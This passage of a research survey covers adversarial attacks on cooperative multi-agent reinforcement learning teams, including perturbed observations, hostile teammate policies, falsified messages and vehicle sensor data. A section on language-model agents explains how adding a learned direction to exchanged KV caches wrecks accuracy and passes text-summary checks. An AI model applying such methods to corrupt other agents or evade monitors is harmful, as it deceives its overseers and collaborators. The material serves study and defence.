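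In a later replication on four other StarCraft maps, *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest change to any feature was between 0.15 and 0.23. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is roughly two to four times the 8/255 budget. The attack also did less damage on these maps, where the teams still won 25% to 47% of their games. The 0% win rate therefore reflects the one evenly matched battle in which it was measured as much as it reflects cooperative teams in general.

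For images, the usual test is whether a person would notice the change. Here nobody looks at the 96 numbers, so it is more useful to ask whether the same action is correct for the false observation as for the true one. If the false observation describes a battle in which retreat is best, a victim that retreats has made no mistake given what it was told. The attack is then more like a forged report than an adversarial example, and training the victim to ignore small perturbations would not stop it.

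### What the adversary needs to know

Lin and colleagues describe their first step as black-box because it doesn't use the model's parameters. It still requires many practice games with the real team, or a good copy of it, in which the adversary chooses the victim's actions and sees the team's reward. The second step is white-box, so it requires the parameters, and the adversary must also read and replace each of the victim's observations before the victim acts. Lin and colleagues suggested that an adversary without the parameters could attack a replica of the victim instead.

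*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) argued that training an adversarial policy is resource-intensive and impractical. It proposed learning a model of how the environment responds to actions and using that model to plan the attack. It also extended such attacks to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, whereas a StarCraft agent picks from a short list of actions.

Chen and colleagues trained replicas of the agents from records of what each had seen and done, then used the replicas' gradients to attack the originals. Their adversary also picks a victim at each step based on the situation. Under this attack, the teams won no games on two of the four StarCraft maps, and 22% and 28% of games on the two largest. The method is black-box in that it never reads the team's parameters, but the adversary can take full control of the victim's actions while learning which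 agent to attack. On the two largest maps, random perturbations of every agent's observations did slightly more damage, but they were about twice as large and much easier to detect.

### Making teammates disagree

Imitating the agents requires records of their actions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) examines what an adversary can do without access to actions, rewards, parameters or the training environment. This adversary tries to make teammates perceive the same situation differently. StarCraft agents, for example, do well by all shooting at the weakest enemy, which they can't do if each of them sees a different enemy as the weakest.

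Their first attack, Misalign, can read the agents' observations as well as alter them. The adversary trains a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of all the others, o₋ᵢ. Its average error is

L(**o**) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖².

If the observations agree, the network can predict them well and L is low. The adversary uses PGD to find the perturbations within the budget that raise L the most. Recordings of only 1,000 steps were enough to train an effective network.

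The second attack, Hadamard, works blind. It adds fixed patterns of +ε and −ε to the observations, chosen so that any two agents' patterns match in exactly half of the affected features. With four agents and four features, the patterns could be:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| Agent 2 | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
| Agent 3 | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |
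| Agent 4 | +ε | −ε | −ε | +ε |

The dot product of any two rows is zero, so the patterns are at right angles to each other. Opposite patterns would pull two agents further apart, but three patterns can't all be opposite to one another.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks, Misalign and Hadamard, in 22 environments: ten grid-based food-gathering tasks, six warehouse robot tasks and six StarCraft battles. In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the two matched or beat an attack based on imitation. Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets in five of the six battles, and came close to a white-box attack in two. Hadamard usually did more damage than random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but was hardly better than noise in three of the battles.

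The white-box attack in this comparison is fairly weak. Like plain FGSM, it only makes each agent's best action less likely, without selecting a harmful replacement. Nearly matching its results is therefore less impressive than matching those of the two-step attack would be.

The main results also come from attacks on every agent at once. When the adversary could alter only some agents' observations, Misalign remained strong as long as it reached at least half of the team. This requires much more access than the 2020 attack, which targeted a single agent, but the adversary needs to know far less.

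Some of the damage would not show up in a count of failures. In the food tasks, Misalign often made the agents slower, and at the largest budget one task took 285% longer than normal. Robots slowed this way would use more energy even if they finished the job.

### Altering observations and actions together

The State-Action Joint Attack in *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, October 2025) combines false observations with altered actions. At every step, it first changes what the victims observe by up to 0.02 per feature and lets them choose their actions, then shifts those actions by up to 0.05. Both phases use projected gradient descent (PGD), guided by the critic, a network that estimates during training how good a joint action is. Since the critic can be wrong, the attack also tries to move the actions as far as possible from what the agents would normally do.

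Guo and colleagues tested SAJA in a simulated chase, with three agents pursuing one prey or six pursuing two. SAJA reduced the reward more than either phase alone in 10 of 12 settings, but the losses were small, between 0.5% and 9.9%. In the worst case, with all three agents under attack, the average reward fell from 194.66 to 175.38. Random changes to observations and actions lowered it to 177.22, so using gradients added less than two points to the loss. Rewards varied by about 90 points from one episode to the next. Even with each average taken over 2,500 episodes, chance could easily explain a two-point gap, but not the full drop of 19 points.

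SAJA often reduced a team's reward by a larger percentage when the team had defences than when it did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that better training gives the attack more accurate gradients. But the defended teams did not necessarily end up with lower rewards. With all three agents under attack, one defended team still earned 130.69, compared with 127.26 for the same team without defences.

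The budgets were very small, so the results don't show that joint attacks are harmless. But SAJA is a white-box attack, and it assumes the adversary can alter an agent's decision before it reaches the motors. An adversary with unlimited access at that point wouldn't need to mislead the agent.

### Damage that the reward does not show

The attacks described so far all try to reduce the team's reward, which an operator would probably be watching. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) instead targets the safety of teams that learn to earn a high reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit.

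Their MinMax Attack, from October 2026, has the same two steps as the 2020 attack, but it allows for teammates who try to compensate. It chooses the victims' target actions by solving

max over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v).

Here a_M stands for the victims' actions, a_U for the other agents' normal actions, v for a limited correction those agents might make, and Q for an estimate of the future safety cost. The inner minimum rules out actions whose danger the teammates could easily cancel. PGD then finds false observations that lead the victims to take the chosen actions.

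In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, one team normally had a safety cost of zero and a reward of 618.7. Attacking one agent with a budget of 0.06 raised the cost to 8.3 and left the reward almost unchanged at 619.3. With three victims, the cost rose to 21.4 and the reward to 626.6. Random noise of the same size caused no safety cost in this team. In another team, noise raised the cost from 66.1 to 95.8, while the attack raised it to 106.5. The adversary again has white-box access, including to the critics. Zhu and colleagues recommend that operators monitor safety costs as well as reward, since they would miss these attacks if they checked only reward.

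### Untested conditions

All of these adversaries directly change the numbers an agent receives. A physical attacker has less freedom. Someone who fakes a GPS signal can move a drone's apparent position, but can't also adjust its battery reading or its view of a teammate by amounts computed from the gradient. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller designed to withstand this kind of attack, but for a drone flying alone. It is still an open question how much worse a team would perform if one member's GPS were false.

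Most of the experiments also continue the attack throughout the episode, so they provide little evidence about what happens after it ends. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured recovery separately by starting teams in the situation an attack had left behind, with no further interference. They ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robots, traffic lights and power grids. Under severe attacks, a team's robustness was a poor predictor of how well it recovered. Robustness to small disturbances of every agent also did not predict robustness to a larger disturbance of one agent. A team that performs well when every member has noisy sensors may therefore still fail when an adversary targets a single member.

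The largest gap is that these experiments do not test agents that can recognise when a teammate has gone wrong and ignore it. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán gave each agent a network that predicts its teammates' actions from its own observations, so it can flag a teammate whose actions are too improbable. They extended the idea to continuous actions in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

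Chen and colleagues tested the first detector against several attacks using F1, a score that equals 1 when the detector catches every abnormal action and raises no false alarms. It scored between 0.61 and 0.79 against the 2020 attack. Against their own attack, which keeps switching victims, the score fell to 0.36 on the largest StarCraft map. But they measured detection and damage separately, so nobody knows how many losses a team would avoid by acting on the alarms.

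Misalign might be easier to detect because it makes the agents' observations hard to predict from one another. A team that pooled its observations could train the same kind of network and watch for a sudden rise in its prediction error. An adversary that knew of this check could limit its attack to avoid detection, but it would presumably do less damage. Andam and colleagues left detection and defences to later work.

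Newer attacks make it harder for teammates to compensate. Wolfpack disrupts one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that react most strongly. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as one of its comparison attacks.

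## A hostile teammate that misleads by its actions

An adversary needs access to its victims' sensors or software to falsify their observations. Many attackers lack this access but can still change what their victims see. For example, a driver cannot add noise to another car's camera image but can swerve in front of that car. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, learned by an agent in the victims' environment, that makes the victims behave badly even though their observations are accurate.

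### Adversarial policies in two-player contests

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it using ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. The blocker had no access to the runner's parameters and needed only 20 million steps of training.

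The new blocker never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner then usually fell over without any contact between them. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's view of its opponent, so that the blocker always seemed to be in a typical starting position. The runner's win rates were:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner's view is frozen |
|---|---|---|
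| Normal blocker | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarial blocker | 14% | 99% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversary almost every time, so the damage must have come from seeing the adversary's body. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, which shows that strange behavior alone was not enough. The adversary had learned particular postures that confused this runner.

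As with image classifiers, the number of features seems to affect how well the attack works. It was much less effective in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, than in one between humanoids, where 24 do.

Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up. (Several of the same researchers later helped to find adversarial policies that beat Go programs stronger than any human player.)

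Gleave and colleagues chose contests partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in cooperative settings such as driving. Ignoring the other agent protects against this attack, and a runner can still compete that way, but a team member could no longer coordinate with its teammates.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) applied the idea to teams in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Their attack, AMI, is named after "minority influence", the social psychology term for a few people swaying a larger group.

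The adversary controls one team member, which it cannot choose. The other members are its victims, and their policies are fixed. The adversary cannot alter their observations or access their parameters or rewards, so the attack is black-box. However, it needs a good simulation of the task with the victims in it. While training in this simulation, the adversary can use the full state of the world and receives its own reward. In StarCraft, this reward rises when its teammates die and falls when enemies do. After training, the adversary acts only on its own observations.

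#### Measuring influence on the victims

A reward for the team's failure gives the adversary little guidance about which of its actions affected whom. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus for influencing the victims. An obvious measure is mutual information, which says how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let a be the adversary's current action, b a victim's next action, and s the current situation, including what the victims are doing now. Then

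I(a; b | s) = −H(b | s, a) + H(b | s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the victim's next action is certain and 1 bit when two actions are equally likely.

The first term is large when the adversary's action makes the victim's next action easy to predict. Li and colleagues call it majority influence, because the easiest way for the adversary to increase it is to conform. Only the adversary can learn, so it adjusts its actions to match what the victims were going to do anyway, and scores well without misleading anyone. Li and colleagues kept only the second term, minority influence, which measures how uncertain the victim's next action is after averaging over the adversary's possible actions.

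Suppose the adversary stays in formation and the victim attacks with probability 0.99. Both entropies are about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0. If the adversary instead behaves oddly, always in the same way, and the victim becomes equally likely to attack or retreat, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is again 0. The mutual information doesn't change when the adversary confuses the victim, whereas the second term rises from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

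#### Choosing a harmful target

Maximising the second term pushes the victims towards random behaviour, which is not necessarily the most harmful kind. The attacks on observations in StarCraft had the same problem, and AMI addresses it in a similar way, by steering each victim towards a chosen action.

A second learner, a reinforcement learning agent called the targeted adversarial oracle, makes that choice. It sees the full state and proposes a target action for each victim at every step. It shares the adversary's goal, so over many games it learns which targets lead to the worst results for the team. It also adapts to what the adversary can achieve, so it can propose a risky action for a victim that is easy to influence and a smaller deviation for one that is not. The adversary needs the oracle only during training.

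The adversary cannot look inside the victims, so a separate network learns to predict their next actions from what they have done before. For tasks with a short list of actions, the bonus for each victim is

−Σ |predicted probability of an action − target|,

where the target is 1 for the oracle's chosen action and 0 for all others. If the oracle wants a victim to retreat and the network predicts a 30% chance of retreat and 70% of attack, the bonus is −(0.7 + 0.7) = −1.4. If the adversary raises the chance of retreat to 60%, the bonus improves to −0.8. The adversary's total reward is its ordinary reward plus λ times the sum of these bonuses, where λ sets how much influence counts.

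#### Results in simulation and on real robots

Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot. They compared it with four earlier attacks, including that of Gleave and colleagues, adapted where necessary to control one member of a team. AMI did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks. They report the results as learning curves of the adversary's reward over five training runs, which show how the attacks rank but not how many more battles the teams lost.

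In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the victims split into two groups, and one met the whole enemy force while the other was still on its way. The victims also spread their fire across many enemies instead of killing them one at a time. The oracle's targets fit this behaviour. Early on, it steered some marines north while the others went east, and later it gave them different enemies to shoot at.

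Li and colleagues removed the two parts of the method one at a time in two tasks, and found that both parts helped in each task. Restoring the majority term made the attack on a simulated running robot weaker than Gleave and colleagues' simpler method, which has no influence bonus.

Li and colleagues also ran AMI on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. As far as they knew, this was the first test of an adversarial policy on real robots. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots. Over ten runs per method, AMI scored 5.43 higher on average than the best earlier attack, a statistically significant difference. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary drove away while the others gathered normally. With AMI, one victim followed the adversary and gathered with it instead of with the group. The harm was modest, though, since the other eight victims still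 gathered.

### Misled, or one member short?

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that AMI's victims may have failed simply because they lost an ally. In their experiments, one team member acting at random sharply raised the failure rate. Lin and colleagues (2020) also found that one fighter acting at random made its StarCraft team lose nearly every game.

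The comparison with earlier attacks partly answers this objection. Every attack took the same member from the team, so AMI's extra damage must come from how the adversary behaved. But some of that behaviour may be plain sabotage. When several agents control one robot's joints, a leg controlled by the adversary slows the robot down whether or not the other legs react to it. Freezing the victims' view of the adversary, as Gleave and colleagues did, would show how much of the damage depends on the victims seeing what the adversary does.

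Peng and colleagues avoided the problem of the lost ally by using bystanders as adversaries. These adversaries belong to no side and take no part in the victims' task, but they share the same space. They learn from a reward for harming or delaying the victims, and another network estimates that reward from what the adversaries can see.

| Task | Victims' win rate, no attack | With hostile bystanders |
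|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, eight marines | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving, three victims | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction, one victim | 72% | 28% |

The victim teams had all their members, so a missing ally cannot explain these losses. But three hostile cars on a highway can cause a crash just by getting in the way, without making anyone believe anything false. The figures therefore measure the harm an outsider can do by its actions, and deception may account for only part of that harm.

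### Openness and wariness

All these victims had trained with their teammates and had good reason to rely on them. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never worked with, without agreeing beforehand on how to do so. For instance, the software running one power plant might have to coordinate with unfamiliar software at another.

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) pointed out that research on ad hoc teamwork almost always assumed that unfamiliar teammates wanted to help. An agent trained on that assumption has little reason to treat a hostile partner differently from an unskilled one. It may make sense to wait for an unskilled partner and help it, but being as patient with a hostile partner gives it more time to do harm. Fujimoto and colleagues argued that researchers need to model a group's openness, meaning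 how new agents enter it. They proposed including how often hostile agents arrive, how much those agents differ from one another, and a reward that accounts for their number and type. Their short paper does not test these proposals.

A made-up example shows why the designer's goal matters. An agent meets a stranger and can either trust it or guard against it, with these returns:

| | Willing partner | Saboteur |
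|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0 |
| Guard | 4 | 1 |

If the designer wants the best worst-case return, the agent should guard, because its worst return is then 1 rather than 0. But guarding gives up 6 points with every willing partner to gain 1 point with a saboteur. The designer could instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible with the same partner. The largest regret is 1 for trusting and 6 for guarding, so under this goal an agent that must choose one of them should trust.

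Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, developed training methods for both goals. As the agent learns, the training program shifts the mix of partners towards those the agent handles worst. For the worst-case return, the ideal solution guarantees that the agent's expected return with any mix of the training partners is at least its return with the worst mix. In tests that included a cooking game, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained with copies of themselves or with an even mix of partners. But the guarantee covers only the training partners, which differed in generosity and caution but all shared at least part of the agent's goal.

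Adding hostile partners to the training set is difficult. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes how a training partner rewarded for exposing an agent's weaknesses can learn a secret handshake and sabotage anyone who fails to complete it. To prevent this, the paper restricts the partner to behaviour that a real collaborator might show. *ROTATE* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with "grim trigger" partners, which permanently stop cooperating after a wrong move. The agent rarely gets a reward with them, so it learns little. Removing saboteurs from training makes sense if the aim is to work well with people, but it leaves the agent with no practice against a hostile teammate.

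Even without hostility, agents find it hard to judge when to cooperate. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) paired an agent with a stranger whose goals might not overlap with its own. In one task, the agent earned 1 point if both went to the same corner and that corner was one of its goals, or 0.2 points for going to the centre alone. When the two had no goal in common, the centre was the right choice, but every method tested sometimes went to a corner and waited for help that never came. An agent trained with a standard algorithm chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

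Their own method largely corrected this in a second task, gathering fruit, where it pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. But it passed up slightly more chances to cooperate than the methods it outperformed. These strangers also gave an honest, though noisy, signal of what they wanted, and a hostile stranger could fake that signal.

Training a team to be wary of attacks can make it play much worse when there is no attack. Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft team against its attackers, which raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

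### Deciding whom to trust

An agent can be more wary of some teammates than of others. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each agent estimates from experience which teammate is hostile and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. A Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, including in the most harmful way.

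Suppose an agent starts by assuming a 10% chance that a teammate is hostile. Loyal teammates leave the formation in 5% of steps and hostile ones in 50%. If the teammate leaves once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is hostile to 53%, and if it leaves again on the next step, to 92%. In practice, a network learns to make this estimate in simulated games where each teammate is labelled as loyal or hostile for training. Earlier defences used one policy for all cases, which tended to make agents too cautious with loyal teammates.

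In one recorded battle where the marines lacked such estimates, a hostile marine walked away and two others followed it, leaving a single marine to face three enemies. In another such battle, the hostile marine moved forward and two damaged marines retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them. Their retreat exposed a weaker teammate to enemy fire.

Across a range of attacks and faults, agents with the new defence earned 25.45% more reward than the alternatives in StarCraft, but only 5.88% more in a foraging task and 5.81% more in a simple matrix game. In these tests, they also cooperated about as well as undefended agents when no teammate was hostile. The conditions were favourable, though, because there was at most one adversary, it was hostile from the start of the episode, and the agents had trained for exactly this situation.

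A patient insider is a harder case. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a central controller that plans every member's action, while hidden insiders replace the actions assigned to them with others. The controller observes the plan, the rewards and the state of the world, but not what each member actually did. Filtering messages does not help, because the harm comes from the action itself.

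Sun and Wang measure security regret, which is how much worst-case return the controller gives up by not using the safest policy. They proved that

security regret = return regret + response gap.

Return regret is the difference between the safest policy's worst-case return and the return the controller received. The response gap is the further damage the insiders could have done but did not. A good learning method can keep the average return regret per episode close to zero over time, but the controller cannot observe the response gap. Suppose a team can take route A or route B, and an insider can wreck only one. As long as the insider wrecks neither, both routes look equally good, and the controller cannot learn which one is safe, however many episodes it plays.

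Choosing actions at random can be essential to the controller's best defence if the insider must commit to its own action before seeing the controller's, but it gains the controller nothing if the insider sees each planned action first. A team may therefore be safer if its members do not learn the whole plan in advance.

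## False messages and false shared sensor data

Teammates often tell each other what they see, and many trained teams do this in numbers instead of words. The sender's neural network compresses an observation into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, or a feature map if the numbers are laid out like a map. The receiver's network then combines the lists from all members. These messages are inputs to the receiver's network much like images, so an adversary can attack that network with methods first developed for images. An insider doesn't have to break into anyone's sensors, because the other members already accept its messages.

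### Adding a small change to a message

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied vehicles and drones that detect objects together. Agent i turns its sensor data xᵢ into a message mᵢ = F(xᵢ), and the receiver fuses all N messages into an output Z = G(m₁, …, m_N). A hostile agent i sends mᵢ + δ instead, where δ solves

max over δ of L( G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N), Z )  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

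L measures how far the receiver's output has moved from Z, its output without the attack, so the adversary doesn't need to know the correct answer. The adversary needs the parameters of G to find δ by projected gradient descent (PGD).

The main difference from an attack on an image is that the adversary controls only part of the input. Suppose the receiver averages the messages and then applies the three-feature classifier from earlier, with weights (2, −3, 4). If the average message is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 0.2 and the answer is "yes". Changing every feature of the average by 0.05 could lower the score by 0.45. But if the adversary is one of two senders and can change each feature of only its own message by 0.05, it can lower the score by half as much, to −0.025, which changes the answer to "no". If it is one of three senders, it can lower the score only to 0.05, and the answer stays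 "yes".

Tu and colleagues' results follow this pattern. In their driving experiment, they simulated the view of each vehicle's lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) from recordings of real drives. One vehicle was hostile and could change each number in its message by up to 0.1. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the receiver misses objects or reports false ones:

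| Vehicles, including the adversary | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Random noise of the same size had no effect. Adding honest senders clearly helped, but six vehicles with one adversary among them still did worse than two honest vehicles. Several adversaries did more damage than one, especially when they coordinated. With three adversaries among four vehicles, the score was 24.3 when they chose their changes separately and 12.1 when they chose them jointly.

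Retraining the receiver against a single adversary brought the score for four vehicles under attack back to 90.0, without lowering the score on genuine messages. Image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images when they are made more robust.

Transfer is also much weaker than it is for images. With two vehicles, messages made for another network with the same design and training data as the victim's lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3. Image models all take the same pixels as input, but training doesn't force two networks to arrange their features in the same way, so the twelfth number in one network's messages might represent what the fortieth does in the other's.

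Tu and colleagues got around this by intercepting real messages and training the copy until another network could no longer distinguish its messages from the real ones. The attack then lowered the score to 72.5, still well above the 7.6 of the white-box attack. A private message format gives a team some protection, but only while outsiders cannot intercept its messages.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

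Tu and colleagues chose the hostile vehicle at random. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, instead looked for the messages that would do the most harm if changed. Their adversary intercepts messages on their way to one agent at a time, and has white-box access to the whole team. For each message from agent j to agent i, it computes

P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂mᵢⱼₖ|,

where mᵢⱼₖ is the k-th number in the message and L is the loss that the adversary wants to increase. The derivatives form a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each input affects the result. A high P means that a small change to this message would have a large effect. The adversary picks the messages with the highest P, attacks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total, and waits until that total exceeds a threshold.

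The standard loss, like plain FGSM, only pushes the victim away from its preferred action. Standen and colleagues proposed a "maximum" loss, which pushes the victim towards the action it values least, and a "weighted" loss, which favours bad actions but also accounts for how easy they are to induce.

They tested the attack on three games: navigation to a landmark, a hunt for moving prey and a traffic junction where cars must avoid collisions. The hunt had one version with four directions of movement and one with diagonal moves as well. The small junction had up to five cars and the large one up to 20. For comparison, they used older rules that pick the moment of attack from the victim's action values, and combined them with randomly chosen messages and the standard loss. The table shows average rewards when agents shared their full observations and the adversary attacked about 75% of steps:

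| Game | No attack | Better Jacobian attack | Best older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hunt, four directions | 42.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| Hunt, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −16.6 |
| Large junction | −28.2 | −190.4 | −261.1 |

The new attacks usually did more damage than the older ones, but often not by much. When the adversary attacked half of the steps on the large junction, the new attacks did the most damage, raising average collisions from 0.14 to 18. At 75% of the steps, they did less damage than at 50%, and less than an older rule.

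Much of the attack's gain on the large junction came from the loss function rather than the choice of messages. When 50% of steps were attacked, the maximum loss reduced the reward to −227.7 with random messages and −218.4 with selected ones. With the standard loss, random messages and the same kind of timing rule, the reward was −31.0.

The reason is probably timing. Cars at the junction can only stop or go, so both losses push the victim towards the same action. Suppose a car assigns 99% probability to stopping. The gradient of the standard loss is then proportional to 0.01, while that of the maximum loss is proportional to 0.99. An adversary guided by the standard loss therefore attacks when the car is undecided and switching its action does little harm. With the maximum loss, it attacks when the car is confident, which is when there is more likely to be a good reason to stop.

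The attack was much less effective against teams trained with Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), whose agents learn to send short messages from a fixed set. It had no significant effect on the four-direction hunt or the large junction. It lowered the reward in the diagonal hunt from 35.5 to 29.7, but the predators still caught about as many prey and just took longer. Each RIAL message was a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so different messages were at least 2 apart, while the adversary could move a message by at most 1. A receiver that rounded to the nearest valid message would undo nearly all of these changes, but the agents in the experiment had no such defence.

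Some attacks helped the team. In navigation with shared observations, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues think the agents had settled into mediocre behavior and the attack sometimes pushed them into better actions. This also weakens the attack's premise, since the adversary relies on the victim's action values to identify harmful actions.

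### Language models that exchange hidden states

Some teams of language models now also share numbers instead of written reasoning. One agent sends another its key-value (KV) cache, the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes text. This avoids the computation needed to generate text and may preserve information that words would lose, but people can't read the cache.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked a chain of four such agents, named planner, critic, refiner and judger. They ran the same problems with and without a malicious text instruction and compared the agents' internal states to find a direction d associated with failure. They then ran the problems without the malicious text and added α·d to the cache that one agent passed to the next, where α sets the strength of the attack.

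Altering the handoff from critic to refiner cut the team's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87.0% to 2.7%. The malicious text itself left accuracy between 21% and 35%. Altering an agent's own hidden states usually did less damage than altering a handoff, but on programming tasks, altering the refiner's hidden states cut accuracy from 60.4% to 3.1%, while altering its handoff to the judger cut it only to 46.3%.

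These figures are for a well-tuned attack, which used a direction optimised by training and the strongest setting that still produced valid answers. A direction found by averaging the differences between the two kinds of run gave a much weaker attack in most cases, and it did not lower the mathematics score when applied at the critic's handoff.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a system in which several specialists each hold part of the evidence and a coordinator gives the final answer. Each specialist sends its KV cache and a short text summary, which a checker can read. On 65 questions, the system's answers were exactly correct 33.8% of the time when specialists shared caches and 23.1% when they shared text alone. A white-box attack that altered the caches but kept their values within the usual range cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%, and a check for unusually large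 values didn't flag it. Checking the summaries didn't help, because a specialist can send an honest summary with a corrupted cache.

Brito and Baquero also attached a cryptographic code to each cache, which exposed all 295 caches they tampered with after sending. But a hostile specialist can produce a valid code for its own false message. This limit applies to any team with a hostile insider, including vehicles on a secure network.

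### Vehicles that share sensor data

In collaborative perception, vehicles pool what their sensors detect, so that a driver's software can know about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. Systems differ in how much processing each vehicle does before it sends anything:

- In early fusion, vehicles send raw lidar points, which the receiver merges before looking for objects. This preserves the most detail but requires a lot of bandwidth.
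- In intermediate fusion, they send feature maps from partway through the detection network. Most current research uses this approach.
- In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects by itself and sends only a list of boxes around them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, compared attacks on all three. One of three to five vehicles was hostile, and it tried to add or hide an object at a chosen place in the victim's view. They used 300 simulated scenarios for each goal:

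| Fusion | False object added | Real object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for adding an object was lenient, because any overlap between a reported box and the chosen place counted as success.

In late fusion, an adversary can easily add an object by sending a false box, but it can't delete a box that an honest vehicle reports. To add an object in early fusion, it must calculate where its laser beams would have hit that object, so that the points look physically possible. This takes some geometry but no knowledge of the victim's network.

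Intermediate fusion is the hardest to attack because feature values have no simple physical meaning. The adversary must find values that produce the intended object after passing through the rest of the victim's network, while honest vehicles send competing features for the same place. This requires the network's parameters, which the adversary can probably get from its own car if all vehicles run the same model. The adversary also has only about a tenth of a second before the next lidar frame, and doesn't yet have the other vehicles' data for that frame. Zhang, Jin and colleagues solved this by using the previous frame to compute each change to the features, then moving that change to the object's new position. They needed only one PGD step per frame because they started from the features of a realistic false object.

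But intermediate fusion offers little protection once an adversary has overcome these difficulties. The attack on it succeeded more often than the attack on early fusion, because feature values don't have to be consistent with the physics of a laser.

A small change to a message can also have effects that are easy to notice. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced the 2021 attack by Tu and colleagues, it created an average of 56 false objects per frame, some of them off the road. The attack succeeded at a chosen location at most 22% of the time.

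Newer attacks are also designed to make the result plausible. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (February 2026), Tao, Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict where the honest vehicles would be least able to contradict a false object. Without a defence, their attack added false objects in 94.3% of cases and hid real ones in 96.8%, about the same as the earlier method. It did better than that method when the vehicles also exchanged maps of free and occupied space to check one another. This defence stopped 83.5% of the earlier attacks that added an object, but only 32.0% of the new ones. The maps helped the adversary by showing it which areas no vehicle could see. The defence still stopped 78.2% of the new attack's attempts to hide an object, because the adversary can't choose where a real object is. All of these tests used simulated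 data.

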